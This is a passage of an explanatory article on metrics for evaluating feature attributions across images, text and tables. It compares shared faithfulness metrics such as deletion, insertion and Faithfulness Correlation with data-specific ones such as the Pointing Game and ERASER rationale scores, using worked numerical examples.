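# Explainability metrics across images, text and tables, and what evaluation libraries support

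## What attribution metrics measure and what they need from the data

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) compute attributions because a neural network with millions of learned parameters gives an answer without a readable reason for it. An attribution metric measures the quality of an attribution as a number. Researchers designed many of these metrics for image classifiers, and they disagree about how well the same metrics work for text and tables.

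### Attributions for an image, a sentence and a table row

Here are three invented examples of attribution scores. An image classifier labels a photograph "dog", and the attribution gives high scores to the patches covering the dog's head and scores near zero to the grass. Software usually draws these scores as a heatmap over the picture. A sentiment classifier labels the sentence "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" as positive, and the attribution might give "superb" +0.6 and "dull" −0.3, where the minus sign means that the word lowered the output. A bank's model uses a table row with four columns to predict a 0.90 probability that a loan applicant will repay, and the attribution gives 0.40 to income, 0.20 to existing debt, 0.10 to years in the current job and 0.10 to age.

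The patch, the word and the column are feature groups, the units that each receive one score. Most attribution methods also need a baseline, a value that replaces a feature group to represent its absence. Most methods are designed so that the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The loan scores add up to 0.80, so if they have this property, the model's output for an all-baseline row is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

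Five methods come up repeatedly in the literature on metrics:

- LIME switches random subsets of feature groups off, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them whose coefficients serve as the scores.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, under which a feature group's score is its average effect on the output over every order in which the groups could join the input.
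- Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the rate at which the output changes with each input value, and multiplies that average by the distance the value has moved.
- Occlusion slides a blank window across the input and records how far the output drops at each position.
- Feature Ablation replaces one feature group at a time with its baseline and takes the change in the output as that group's score.

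Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, and a disagreement doesn't always mean that one of them has failed. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each number a score of ½. Against the baseline (1, 0), it gives them 0 and 1, because only the second number differs from its baseline. Both results are correct for their baselines. The differences can be large on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone choosing a method therefore needs a way to tell better attributions from worse ones.

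### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

Viewers who judge an attribution by eye are judging its plausibility, which is how well it matches what people consider the right evidence. This can differ from its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model's output depends on. Suppose the classifier relies on the grass in the dog photograph because it learned that dogs tend to stand on grass, but a faulty attribution method highlights the dog. Most viewers will accept the heatmap even though the model and the explanation are both wrong, because it looks exactly as it would if both were right. A heatmap that highlights the grass is just as ambiguous, since it could be a correct explanation of a bad model or a wrong explanation of a good one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sets out these four cases and finds that viewers who judge by appearance reach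 the right conclusion only when the model and the explanation are both sound. The most serious mistake is to trust a flawed model.

Researchers evaluate explanations with human studies and automatic metrics. In human studies, laypeople or experts rate explanations or use them to attempt a task. Automatic metrics produce a score without participants. Dembinsky and colleagues regard human studies as the gold standard for testing whether explanations help people, but treat faithfulness as a separate question. Ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background, and developers who judge their own systems are prone to confirmation bias. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Quantus*, more bluntly call humans "questionable judges of quality".

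Nobody normally knows the correct attribution, so automatic metrics have no direct standard to compare against. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that this is true even when a data set's builders planted the relevant features, because the model may have learned to use something else. Most metrics therefore test whether an attribution has a property that a good one should have. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers, kept 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They count 25 groups as applicable to attributions, and the rest apply to other kinds of explanation, such as counterfactual examples.

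### Six families of metrics

Quantus, an open-source Python library for evaluating explanations, sorts its metrics into six families: faithfulness, stability (called "robustness" in Quantus), localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explainability for models that combine several data types, adopts this grouping for its survey of metrics.

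**Faithfulness** metrics test whether the feature groups with high scores are the ones that affect the output. Most remove feature groups by replacing them with baselines, then compare the change in the output with the scores. Unordered metrics remove random subsets. For example, Faithfulness Correlation reports the correlation, over many subsets, between the sum of a subset's scores and the drop in output when that subset is removed, so a higher value is better. Ordered metrics remove feature groups in order of their scores. The best-known is Pixel-Flipping, which plots the model's output as a deletion curve while feature groups are removed from most to least important.

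The loan application has few enough columns to work through by hand. The model's output starts at 0.90, and the columns are removed in order of their scores.

| Columns removed so far | Fraction of the row | Output | Area of the strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | |
| Income | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1750 |
| Income, debt | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1000 |
| Income, debt, years in job | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.0625 |
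| All four | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.0375 |

Hedström and colleagues use the trapezoid rule to turn the curve into one number. Each strip's area is the average of the outputs at its two ends, multiplied by its width. The area of the strip for income is (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 × 0.25 = 0.175, and the four areas add up to 0.375.

A lower area is better because the output should fall early if the attribution ranks the most important columns first. If each column contributes its fixed amount regardless of the others, removing them in the opposite order, from age first to income last, gives outputs of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.10, and the area rises to 0.625. A random order would average 0.5. The original and reversed curves both start at 0.90 and end at 0.10 because the full and empty rows are the same, so their areas differ only because of the three outputs in between.

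The area depends partly on where the curve starts, so we can use it to compare two attributions for the same row and model, but a low area for another row may only mean that the model was less confident there. The area also ignores the size of the scores. An attribution that gave income 0.77 and the other columns about 0.01 each would get the same 0.375, as long as it kept the columns in the same order. Faithfulness Correlation uses the sizes, which is one reason two metrics in the same family can rank methods differently. In an illustration by Hedström and colleagues, with three attribution methods on images of digits, the plain gradient method came first under one of these two metrics and last under the other.

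**Stability** metrics measure how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the model's output stays about the same. The Local Lipschitz Estimate draws several inputs close to the original, computes an attribution for each, and divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input. It reports the largest ratio, and lower is better. According to the Quantus documentation, these metrics have to recompute the explanations, so the user must supply the attribution method, not just a stored attribution.

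**Localisation** metrics measure how far an attribution falls inside a region that people have marked as relevant, such as a box around the dog. The Pointing Game checks whether the highest score lies inside the region, and Relevance Mass Accuracy measures the share of the total score inside it. Hedström and colleagues had to choose their test data sets according to whether such markings existed. In two of them, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, the boxes cover about 35% of the image, so an attribution spread evenly over every pixel would put about 35% of its score inside. Quantus' *User guidelines* note that if the model ignores the object, a localisation metric can give a bad result however good the explanation is. For example, a faithful attribution for the dog classifier that relies on grass would score badly. In this respect, localisation is closer to plausibility than to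 faithfulness.

**Complexity** metrics measure how widely an attribution is spread over the feature groups, because a short explanation is thought to be easier to use. A common choice is entropy. The loan scores make up 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of their total, which gives an entropy of 1.21. The maximum is 1.39, for four equal scores, and the minimum is 0, for an attribution that puts everything on one column. Lower entropy is better, but for Sparseness, a metric in the same family, higher is better. Neither metric uses the model, so an attribution that put everything on the wrong column would still get a perfect complexity score.

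**Randomisation** metrics check whether an attribution changes when something it should depend on changes. The Model Parameter Randomisation Test scrambles the model's parameters layer by layer, recomputes the attribution each time, and correlates it with the original. A low correlation is better, because an attribution that stays the same after scrambling cannot have depended on what the model had learned. The Random Logit Test leaves the parameters alone and compares the attributions for two different classes.

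**Axiomatic** metrics check whether an attribution meets a formal requirement. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output minus the baseline output. The loan attribution meets this requirement, since 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.90 − 0.10. Input Invariance adds a constant shift to the input and requires the attribution to stay the same if the model does not respond to the shift. Hedström and colleagues left axiomatic metrics out of their experiments because they found the empirical tests too ambiguous.

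### What each family needs

Besides the model and the attribution, a metric may need up to five things from its user: a division of the input into feature groups, a baseline for each group, a definition of a small change to the input, a region that people have marked, and access to the model's parameters. The table shows which of these each family of metrics usually needs.

| Family | Feature group | Baseline | Small change | Marked region | Model parameters |
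|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stability | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Localisation | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Complexity | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Randomisation | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, except Random Logit |
| Axiomatic | Yes | For completeness | No | No | No |

Every family needs feature groups, because an attribution has one score for each group. Several of the entries marked "No" have exceptions. For example, Relative Representation Stability compares changes in the attribution with changes in the model's internal representations, so it needs access to those representations. A metric that reruns the attribution method also depends on any baseline that method uses. The *API* documentation for Xplique, another Python library, divides metrics mainly by whether they need the attribution method itself. Its fidelity and complexity metrics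 work with attributions from any source, while its stability and randomisation metrics need the method.

These needs are not equally easy to meet for every data type. Complexity asks for almost nothing, and a list of four scores will do as well as a heatmap. A small change is easy to define for a pixel's brightness or an applicant's income, but much less so for a word, since even a close synonym is a different word. Marked regions cost human labour for any kind of input. Dembinsky and colleagues sort their 41 groups by a similar scale of demands. They find that 26 groups only inspect the explanation or observe the model, 7 alter the input, 6 alter the model, and 2 require a specially built data set or model. (These counts include metrics for explanations other than attributions.)

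### Three ways a metric can be tied to a data type

Sometimes only a metric's implementation limits it to one type of data. Region Perturbation works like Pixel-Flipping but removes square patches instead of single pixels, and the Quantus implementation cuts those patches out of a three-dimensional image array. The documentation therefore restricts the metric to images and adds that other data types might need changes to the code. The idea of removing several neighbouring parts at once also applies to text, and a programmer could write a version that removes phrases. A metric's name doesn't reliably indicate which data types it supports. Quantus lists Pixel-Flipping as suitable for images, tables and time series, though not for text.

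In other cases the procedure relies on a property of the data. ROAD, another faithfulness metric, removes the most important pixels and fills each gap with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels. This works because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated, such as income and postcode, so a programmer could adapt the code to score a table row, but the filled-in values would be meaningless. The Quantus documentation describes this way of filling gaps as suited only to images. IROF also depends on image structure, because it removes segments found by an image-segmentation algorithm, and Quantus restricts it in the same way.

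A metric is most closely tied to a data type when what it measures makes sense only for that type. InterpretDL's *Model Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* describes the Pointing Game as assuming that an explanation should align with the visual objects. A photograph of a dog shows the dog at some location, but a loan application has no object to locate, and neither new code nor a better way of filling gaps would supply one. Experts could mark the columns that ought to matter, but the metric would then measure agreement with their opinion of lending instead of alignment with an object.

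Software labels do not distinguish these cases. Quantus marks both Region Perturbation and ROAD as image-only, although to work on other data types, Region Perturbation needs some reprogramming and ROAD needs a new removal method.

Dembinsky and colleagues hold that, with a few exceptions, metrics do not depend on the data format. This is the basis for arguing that the same metrics should be used for every data type. Those who argue that each data type needs its own metrics can cite the warning from Quantus that most metrics come from image classification and that it is often unclear how to adapt their settings to anything else.

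## The case for using one metric on every data type

A faithfulness metric takes a list of feature groups and their scores, removes some of the groups, and records how the model's output changes. It doesn't use the contents of the groups, so it applies to any input that can be divided into removable parts, whether those are image patches, words or table columns. On this view, one good set of faithfulness metrics is enough, and a separate set for each data type would only make results harder to compare.

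### From images to other data

*RISE* (2018) introduced deletion and insertion for image classifiers. Deletion works like Pixel-Flipping. Insertion starts from a baseline image and adds the pixels back, most important first, so a good attribution makes the output rise early. Researchers have since applied both metrics to other data types with few changes. *TimeREISE* (2022) uses them to rank attribution methods for time series, and its baseline for insertion is a series of mean values.

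Other metrics have spread in the same way. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, describe word deletion, a test for text classifiers, as a variation of Pixel-Flipping. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds that all the faithfulness metrics it reviews check whether the features marked as important significantly affect the model. For tables, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) selects Faithfulness Estimate from Quantus as well suited to classification. That metric measures how well the importance scores agree with changes in the model's output.

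If a metric's default settings don't suit the data, changing the feature groups may be enough, without changing the calculation. Faithfulness Correlation in Quantus removes random individual pixels by default, which treats pixels as independent even though they form edges, textures and objects. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) therefore removes patches instead, using the same formula.

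Shared metrics also give researchers less freedom to choose a test that favours their own work. Wang and Wang complain that many metrics are introduced alongside new explanation methods to show off those methods' advantages. A metric that already exists for images is harder to tailor to a new method for text. The M4 benchmark, which covers several data types, builds on the same idea.

### One notation for images, text and tables

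*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) develops this view furthest. It writes ten faithfulness metrics in one notation and trains a neural network to produce attributions that score well on all ten. In this notation, an input is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where each xᵢ is one feature group. For an image, xᵢ holds the pixels of a patch. For text, it is a token embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word or part of a word. For a table row, it is a single value.

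The other symbols are the same for all three:

- f(x) is the model's output, such as the probability of the predicted class.
- s = (s₁, …, sₙ) is the attribution, with every score between 0 and 1.
- π is the order of the groups by score, so π(1) is the most important group.
- I is a set of groups, and x \ I is the input after their removal.
- x° is the baseline input, in which every group is absent, and x° ∪ I is the baseline input with the groups in I put back.
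- Δ(I) is the effect of removing I, for example the size of the difference between f(x) and f(x \ I).
- τ is a correlation between two lists of numbers, from −1 to 1.

In this notation, the three best-known metrics are short.

| Metric | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | τ between Σ sᵢ (summed over the groups in I) and Δ(I), across many sets I | Higher |
| Deletion | (1/n) × Σ f(x \ {π(1), …, π(k)}), summed over k = 1, …, n | Lower |
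| Insertion | (1/n) × Σ f(x° ∪ {π(1), …, π(k)}), summed over k = 1, …, n | Higher |

(Guo and colleagues write deletion and insertion as integrals and allow other measures of how much of the output survives. With the model's output as that measure, the integrals equal these sums.)

For the loan application, the deletion formula gives (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.275. The trapezoid rule gave 0.375 because it also uses the starting output of 0.90. The gap of 0.10 is the same for every order of the columns, so both versions rank attributions for this row identically. If each column contributes a fixed amount, insertion produces outputs of 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, which average 0.725.

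Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) introduced Faithfulness Correlation in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. They fix the number of features in each set, sample sets of that size at random, and warn that a sample may give an inaccurate estimate. The formula in *DeepFaith* covers sets of every size, which can change the result. Adding 0.1 to every feature's score has no effect on the correlation when all the sets are the same size, but it can when the sizes vary, because larger sets gain more.

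Evaluators also choose how to measure the model's output. *TimeREISE* calculates its curves from classification accuracy instead of the output for one class. Wang and Wang show that accuracy can mislead even for a linear model. The feature that most supports the predicted class may support another class just as much, so removing it lowers both outputs and leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Why some metrics use scores and others use order

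Four of the ten metrics in *DeepFaith* use the attribution scores themselves, including Faithfulness Correlation and infidelity, which Guo and colleagues rewrite as a correlation. The other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the order of the scores. Sorting the scores gives this order, but the scores cannot be recovered from it.

Deletion could not distinguish the original loan attribution from the one that assigned almost all the importance to income. Faithfulness Correlation can, since it is 1.00 for the original and 0.94 for the other when one column is removed at a time.

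Both kinds of metric exist because people can read the same list of scores as a prediction of how far the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to select a few important features (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A metric that uses the scores tests the prediction, and a metric that uses the order tests the ranking.

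Some attributions support only one of these readings. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network called Ra-NEM to rank pixels. Its scores do not reflect the size of any change in the output, so they evaluate it with metrics that test order. The plain gradient can fail even as a ranking of contributions, because it measures how sensitive the output is to a small change. In a linear model, a feature with weight 0.5 and value 2 contributes 1.0, while a feature with weight 0.8 and value 1 contributes 0.8. The gradient ranks the second feature higher, although setting the first to zero lowers the output more. Wang and Wang conclude that Pixel-Flipping is a fair test only of attributions meant to measure contributions.

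To choose between Faithfulness Correlation and deletion, an evaluator needs to know how people will use the attribution. That question is the same for pixels, words and columns, which supports using shared metrics across data types.

### The same deletion calculation for a sentence and a photograph

The deletion calculation for the loan row also works for a four-word review, "Truly superb acting throughout", and for a dog photograph divided into four patches. The outputs below are invented, and the areas again use the trapezoid rule.

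| Step | Loan row | Sentence | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the input | Four columns | Four words | Four patches |
| 2. Choose a replacement | The column's average | A placeholder token | A grey square |
| 3. Sort by score | Income, debt, years in job, age | superb, truly, acting, throughout | Head, body, legs, grass |
| 4. Record the outputs | 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.55, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.96, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 |
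| 5. Calculate the area | 0.375 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Only steps 1 and 2 depend on the data type. Steps 3 to 5 sort a list, run the model five times and average the outputs, so the same code works for images, text and tables. Step 2 also has a common form, since each group is either kept or replaced as a whole. Møller and colleagues note that a half-erased pixel may still be a valid input but a half-erased word may not. They train Ra-NEM with all-or-nothing removal, which they expect will make it easier to adapt to text.

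The areas can't be compared directly, just as they can't for two different loan rows. The model's output for a sentence made only of placeholders is 0.50, so the sentence's curve has less room to fall than the photograph's. If each part contributes a fixed amount, the average area for a random order would be 0.70 for the sentence and 0.50 for the photograph.

### Can one attribution be the best on all ten metrics?

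Besides a shared notation, Guo and colleagues state a theorem that one attribution can be optimal on all ten metrics at once. If it holds, researchers would have a single target on any data type, and disagreements between metrics would only reflect how far each attribution fell short of it.

The theorem assumes that there are scores that, for every collection of sets, give the highest possible correlation between the sets' total scores and the effects of removing them. The result for the four metrics that use scores then follows almost immediately, because each of them is a correlation of this kind.

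The first claim in the proof for the six metrics that use order is that a set of groups with a higher total score must have a larger effect when removed. Otherwise, some other scores would match the effects better, which contradicts the assumption. The k groups with the highest scores have the highest total of any k groups, so removing them has the largest effect, and the deletion curve is as low as possible at every step. The result for insertion follows if both metrics use the same replacement, because keeping the top k groups is the same as removing all the others.

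If one set contains another, no non-negative scores can give the larger set a lower total, so the "other scores" in the argument's first step do not exist. This gap does not invalidate the theorem, which only needs to compare sets of equal size. The greater problem is that suitable scores may not exist at all.

An exclusive-or of two features shows this (an original check, not one from *DeepFaith*). Suppose a form has two tick-boxes, both ticked, and a model outputs 1 if exactly one is ticked and 0 otherwise. Removing a box means unticking it.

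| Boxes removed | Output | Effect | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 | s₁ |
| Second | 1 | 1 | s₂ |
| Both | 0 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ |

Removing either box alone changes the output, but removing both does not. With non-negative scores, the total for both boxes cannot be lower than the total for either one.

For the collection "none, first, both", the effects are 0, 1 and 0. Non-negative scores can reach a correlation of at most 0.5, and only if s₁ is positive and s₂ is zero. For "none, second, both", they reach 0.5 only if s₂ is positive and s₁ is zero. No scores can meet both conditions, so no attribution is best for every collection. Allowing negative scores doesn't help, because the scores (1, −1) give a correlation of 1 for the first collection but −1 for the second. Across all four sets, the correlation is zero for any scores that are not both zero, so Faithfulness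 Correlation cannot separate good attributions from bad ones here.

The tick-box example disproves the assumption, but it doesn't show whether one order could still be the best for both deletion and insertion, because the output goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 whichever box goes first. A second original example settles this. A bank's model outputs 0.9 for anyone with both a guarantor and collateral, 0.6 for anyone else with a high income, and 0.1 for everyone else. One applicant has a guarantor, collateral and a high income.

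| Order, most important first | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, guarantor, collateral | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Guarantor, income, collateral | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Guarantor, collateral, income | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Swapping guarantor and collateral gives the same results, so the table covers all six orders. The best order puts income first for insertion but second for deletion, so no single order is optimal on both metrics, even though they use the same model, applicant and replacements. Income is the only column that raises the output by itself, but removing it from the full application doesn't change the output, because the guarantor and collateral are enough to maintain it.

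An attribution scores well on insertion if it finds features that are sufficient, and on deletion if it finds features that the output depends on. Shanklin and colleagues draw the same distinction but reach a different conclusion from Guo and colleagues about what a common notation can do. They write eight metrics in one form, including two for selected words and one from image classification, and prove that some can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that such metrics test different claims, so people should choose between them based on how they will use the explanation.

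Møller and colleagues prove that if the best set of features at each size contains the best set of the size below, the order with the best insertion area also gives the best set at every size. The bank's model doesn't meet this condition, because income is the best single column to keep but guarantor and collateral are the best pair. Møller and colleagues call the condition "arguably unrealistic" for many real models, but add that anyone who presents a single heatmap implicitly relies on it.

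*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) proves a related result about scores that must match the exact change in output when features are removed. If a model multiplies two features that are both 1, removing either or both lowers the output by 1. Each score would then have to be 1, but so would their sum, which is impossible. The paper proves lower bounds on the total error for simple products of this kind and calculates that these bounds grow exponentially with the number of features. Scoring features in groups removes the error, and m suitable groups are enough for a polynomial with m terms. The choice of groups therefore limits how faithful any attribution can be, which also matters when grouping the words in a document.

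Insertion and deletion also conflict on real images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharper heatmaps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones do better on insertion. RISE did especially well on insertion, while the paper's own method led on deletion.

The assumption holds for some models. If every feature contributes a fixed positive amount, as in the original loan example, those amounts are the ideal scores for every collection of sets. Wang and Wang make the same point about Pixel-Flipping, which treats features as independent even though they are independent only in additive models.

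### DeepFaith's test on images, text and tables

Guo and colleagues tested their approach on 12 tasks, using six models and six data sets. Six tasks used photographs or retinal scans, four used film reviews or news articles, and two used tables of health measurements or wholesale customers' spending.

For each task, they trained an explainer, a neural network that takes an input and produces its attribution. They computed attributions with existing methods, 14 for images and eight for text and tables, then removed near-duplicates and discarded any attribution that fell below a cut-off on any of the ten metrics. The explainer first learned to imitate the remaining attributions. Its training then shifted towards maximising the correlation between total scores and the effects of removal, using the formula for Faithfulness Correlation.

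They then ranked the explainer against the existing methods on each of the ten metrics and averaged the ranks. It had the best average rank on all 12 tasks, tying for first on the two news tasks. This is good evidence that one procedure can run on all three data types. It is weaker evidence that the explainer's attributions are more faithful, because the explainer was trained on the kind of metric later used to score it. Its high scores mainly show that the training worked, although it had not simply memorised the answers, since the test inputs were new.

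On the wholesale customers data, the explainer's Faithfulness Correlation was 0.961, while no existing method scored above 0.186. On deletion, where lower is better, it came last with 0.551, while the other eight methods scored between 0.478 and 0.516. Its success on the metric it had trained for did not carry over to deletion, which is not apparent from its average rank of 1.8.

The results on the retinal scans were similar. With DeiT, an image classifier, the explainer came first on only one of the ten metrics, insertion, and seven different methods led on at least one metric. The experiments therefore never produced an attribution that was best on every metric. This does not refute the theorem, because a trained network can only approximate the ideal attribution.

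Some of the scores should also be read with caution. In the health data, all eight existing methods had the same deletion score, 0.875, while the explainer scored 0.031. Each row has eight columns, so a method would score seven eighths, or 0.875, if the output stayed at 1 until the last column was removed. Guo and colleagues say that their removal procedures are too complex for such a simple model. The test may also have ordered the columns wrongly, since eight different methods would rarely all make the same mistake. The detailed scores for DeiT on photographs are identical to those for another model on retinal scans, so readers cannot check that task.

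Møller and colleagues also trained Ra-NEM on the metric they then used to evaluate it, but they tested other properties too. Ra-NEM had the best average score for insertion minus deletion across four image classifiers, although it came fifth on one of them. It was also the most stable method, and its attributions changed when the researchers randomised the model's parameters. The stability and randomisation results are more informative because Ra-NEM was not trained directly for either property.

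### What the symbol for removal leaves open

Because the formula is common to all data types, the same few lines of code can compute deletion, insertion or Faithfulness Correlation for any input, given a list of groups and a way to remove them. But removal may not mean the same thing each time, because x \ I stands for whatever replacement the user has chosen. Guo and colleagues list noise, baseline values and interpolation as options, but they do not say which they used for each data type. They also changed the number of elements removed at a time, from 3,136 for images to 10 for text and 1 for tables. The figure of 3,136 presumably counts pixels, since an image had only 196 patches.

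The choice of what replaces the removed features can change the result even within one data type. Møller and colleagues evaluated the same image classifier with three replacements. Ra-NEM's score for insertion minus deletion was 0.466 when they set the removed pixels to zero, 0.429 with random noise and 0.261 with a blurred image. The three methods they compared ranked in the same order each time, which suggests that rankings depend less on the replacement than scores do.

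The replacements for deleted features differ in kind across data types. Sarpong and Commey list the population mean, a blurred image and a paraphrase of a sentence among the common reference inputs. Replacing an applicant's income with the average describes another applicant who might well exist, but replacing "superb" with a placeholder gives "Truly [blank] acting throughout", which no reviewer would write. The deletion formula treats both results as the input without its most important part.

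## The case for metrics made for one data type

Faithfulness metrics are the easiest to share across data types because the deletion formula works on any input that divides into removable parts. The case for separate metrics rests mainly on localisation, stability and randomisation. Localisation relies on objects having a position in the image, stability on pixel values that can change slightly, and randomisation on the layers of parameters in the neural network that classifies the image. Other data types and models may lack these features.

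### Finding an object in a picture

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Pointing Game to test heatmaps on photographs that may contain several objects. The evaluator names a category present in the photograph, such as "dog", and counts a hit if the heatmap's highest-scoring point lies on a marked dog and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for a category is hits / (hits + misses), and the final score is the average over all categories. Zhang and colleagues also counted points up to 15 pixels outside the marked region as hits, because one of the methods they compared produced heatmaps only seven pixels across.

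*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) proposed relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total score that falls inside a marked region. Suppose an attribution for a dog photograph gives 0.50 to the head, 0.25 to the body, 0.10 to the legs and 0.15 to the grass. If people have marked the head, body and legs, the mass accuracy is 0.85. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the top-scoring parts that fall inside the region, counting only as many parts as the region contains. The region in this example has three parts, and the three highest scores belong to the head, body and grass, so the rank accuracy is 2/3.

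Both kinds of metric need corrections that only make sense for pictures. The main subject of a photograph is often near the middle, so always pointing at the centre scores 69.5% in the Pointing Game on VOC07, a standard set of photographs. One attribution method that Zhang and colleagues tested scored less than that, 68.1%, with one classifier. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, pointing at the centre scores only 27.7%. A Pointing Game result therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for pointing at the centre on the same dataset.

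A table row has no equivalent of an image's centre, because the position of a column carries no information. A bank could reorder the columns of its applicant data and retrain the same kind of model without losing anything, but reordering the pixels in a photograph of a dog would make the dog unrecognisable. Income is also in the same column for every applicant, whereas a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph.

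In the loan example, if experts marked income and debt as relevant, those columns would account for 0.60 / 0.80 = 75% of the total score. But experts would probably mark the same columns for most applicants, so the result wouldn't show whether the attribution reflected anything specific to this row.

### Marking the evidence in a text

Text has a closer counterpart to the marked region, since people can underline the words that justify a label, known as a rationale. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven data sets with human rationales, including film reviews, factual claims and reports of medical trials. They compare the rationales with attributions in three ways, which a six-word review with invented scores can illustrate. People have marked "truly superb acting" as the evidence that the review is positive.

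| Word | Dull | plot | but | truly | superb | acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Marked by people | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Token-level F1** compares the individual words an attribution selects with the words people marked. Suppose the attribution selects its two highest-scoring words, "superb" and "acting", and people marked those two and one other. Both selected words were marked, so precision is 2/2 = 1. Two of the three marked words were selected, so recall is 2/3. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.80.

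**Overlap F1**, also known as IOU F1, compares phrases. The selected phrase "superb acting" and the marked phrase "truly superb acting" share two of their three distinct words, so their overlap is 2/3. ERASER counts an overlap above 0.5 as a match. The only selected phrase matches the only marked phrase, so the overlap F1 is 1 even though the selected phrase omits "truly".

**Area under the precision-recall curve** uses the full ranking, so it needs no cut-off. The evaluator goes down the list from the highest score and records the precision each time a marked word appears. "Superb" and "acting" come first and second, so the precision is 1 at both. "Truly" comes fourth, after "but", so the precision there is 3/4. The average of the three precisions, 0.92, is the usual estimate of the area.

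These scores depend on how thoroughly people marked the text. Many annotators stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, so an attribution that finds further evidence loses precision. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive marks for some of the test data for this reason. Annotators also disagree with each other. Their average agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across six of the data sets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

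### Why agreement with people is not faithfulness

Like localisation metrics, rationale scores measure plausibility, because they don't check what the model does when the evidence changes. The classifier of the six-word review might have learned to rely on "but" because reviewers who write it usually go on to praise the film. A faithful attribution that selected only that word would then have a token-level F1 of 0.

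Real models rely on evidence of this kind. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives the example of the surname "Kolstad", which occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts. Eleven of those occurrences are in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns the name as a sign of that topic. One attribution method highlighted the name, but the human annotator had not marked it. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the heatmap for "father" in a family photograph mostly covered the child. They suggest that the classifier relies on a child being present to identify a father.

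ERASER's results show that a method can score well on agreement with people and poorly on the effect of removal. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which a network uses internally to combine words, with other ways of scoring the words. On the medical trial reports, attention weights agreed with people far better than random scores did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.506 against 0.014. But removing the words with the highest attention weights had almost no effect on the output, and neither did removing random words. The model classified these reports poorly, which makes small effects hard to interpret. It was far more accurate on film reviews, where attention again beat LIME on agreement with people (0.417 to 0.280) but lost to it on the effect of removal (0.129 to 0.187). On e-SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, LIME led on both measures.

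Researchers can narrow the gap by controlling what a model could have used. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 images of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface and asked a neural network questions such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of. The background contains no useful information, so a high score there is more likely to be a real error than in a photograph. This method still requires a judgement about which objects matter. If the question is how many objects are to the left of a cube, the relevant region could be the cube alone or also include the objects to be counted. For complex questions, Arras and colleagues therefore marked several versions of the relevant region, from strict to generous.

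### Are ERASER's faithfulness metrics new?

DeYoung and colleagues test faithfulness separately, using two metrics that are now common for text. Let f(x) be the model's probability for the predicted class and r the words that the explanation selects. Then:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better because removing the important words should lower the model's output. Lower sufficiency is better because the important words alone should be enough to maintain the output.

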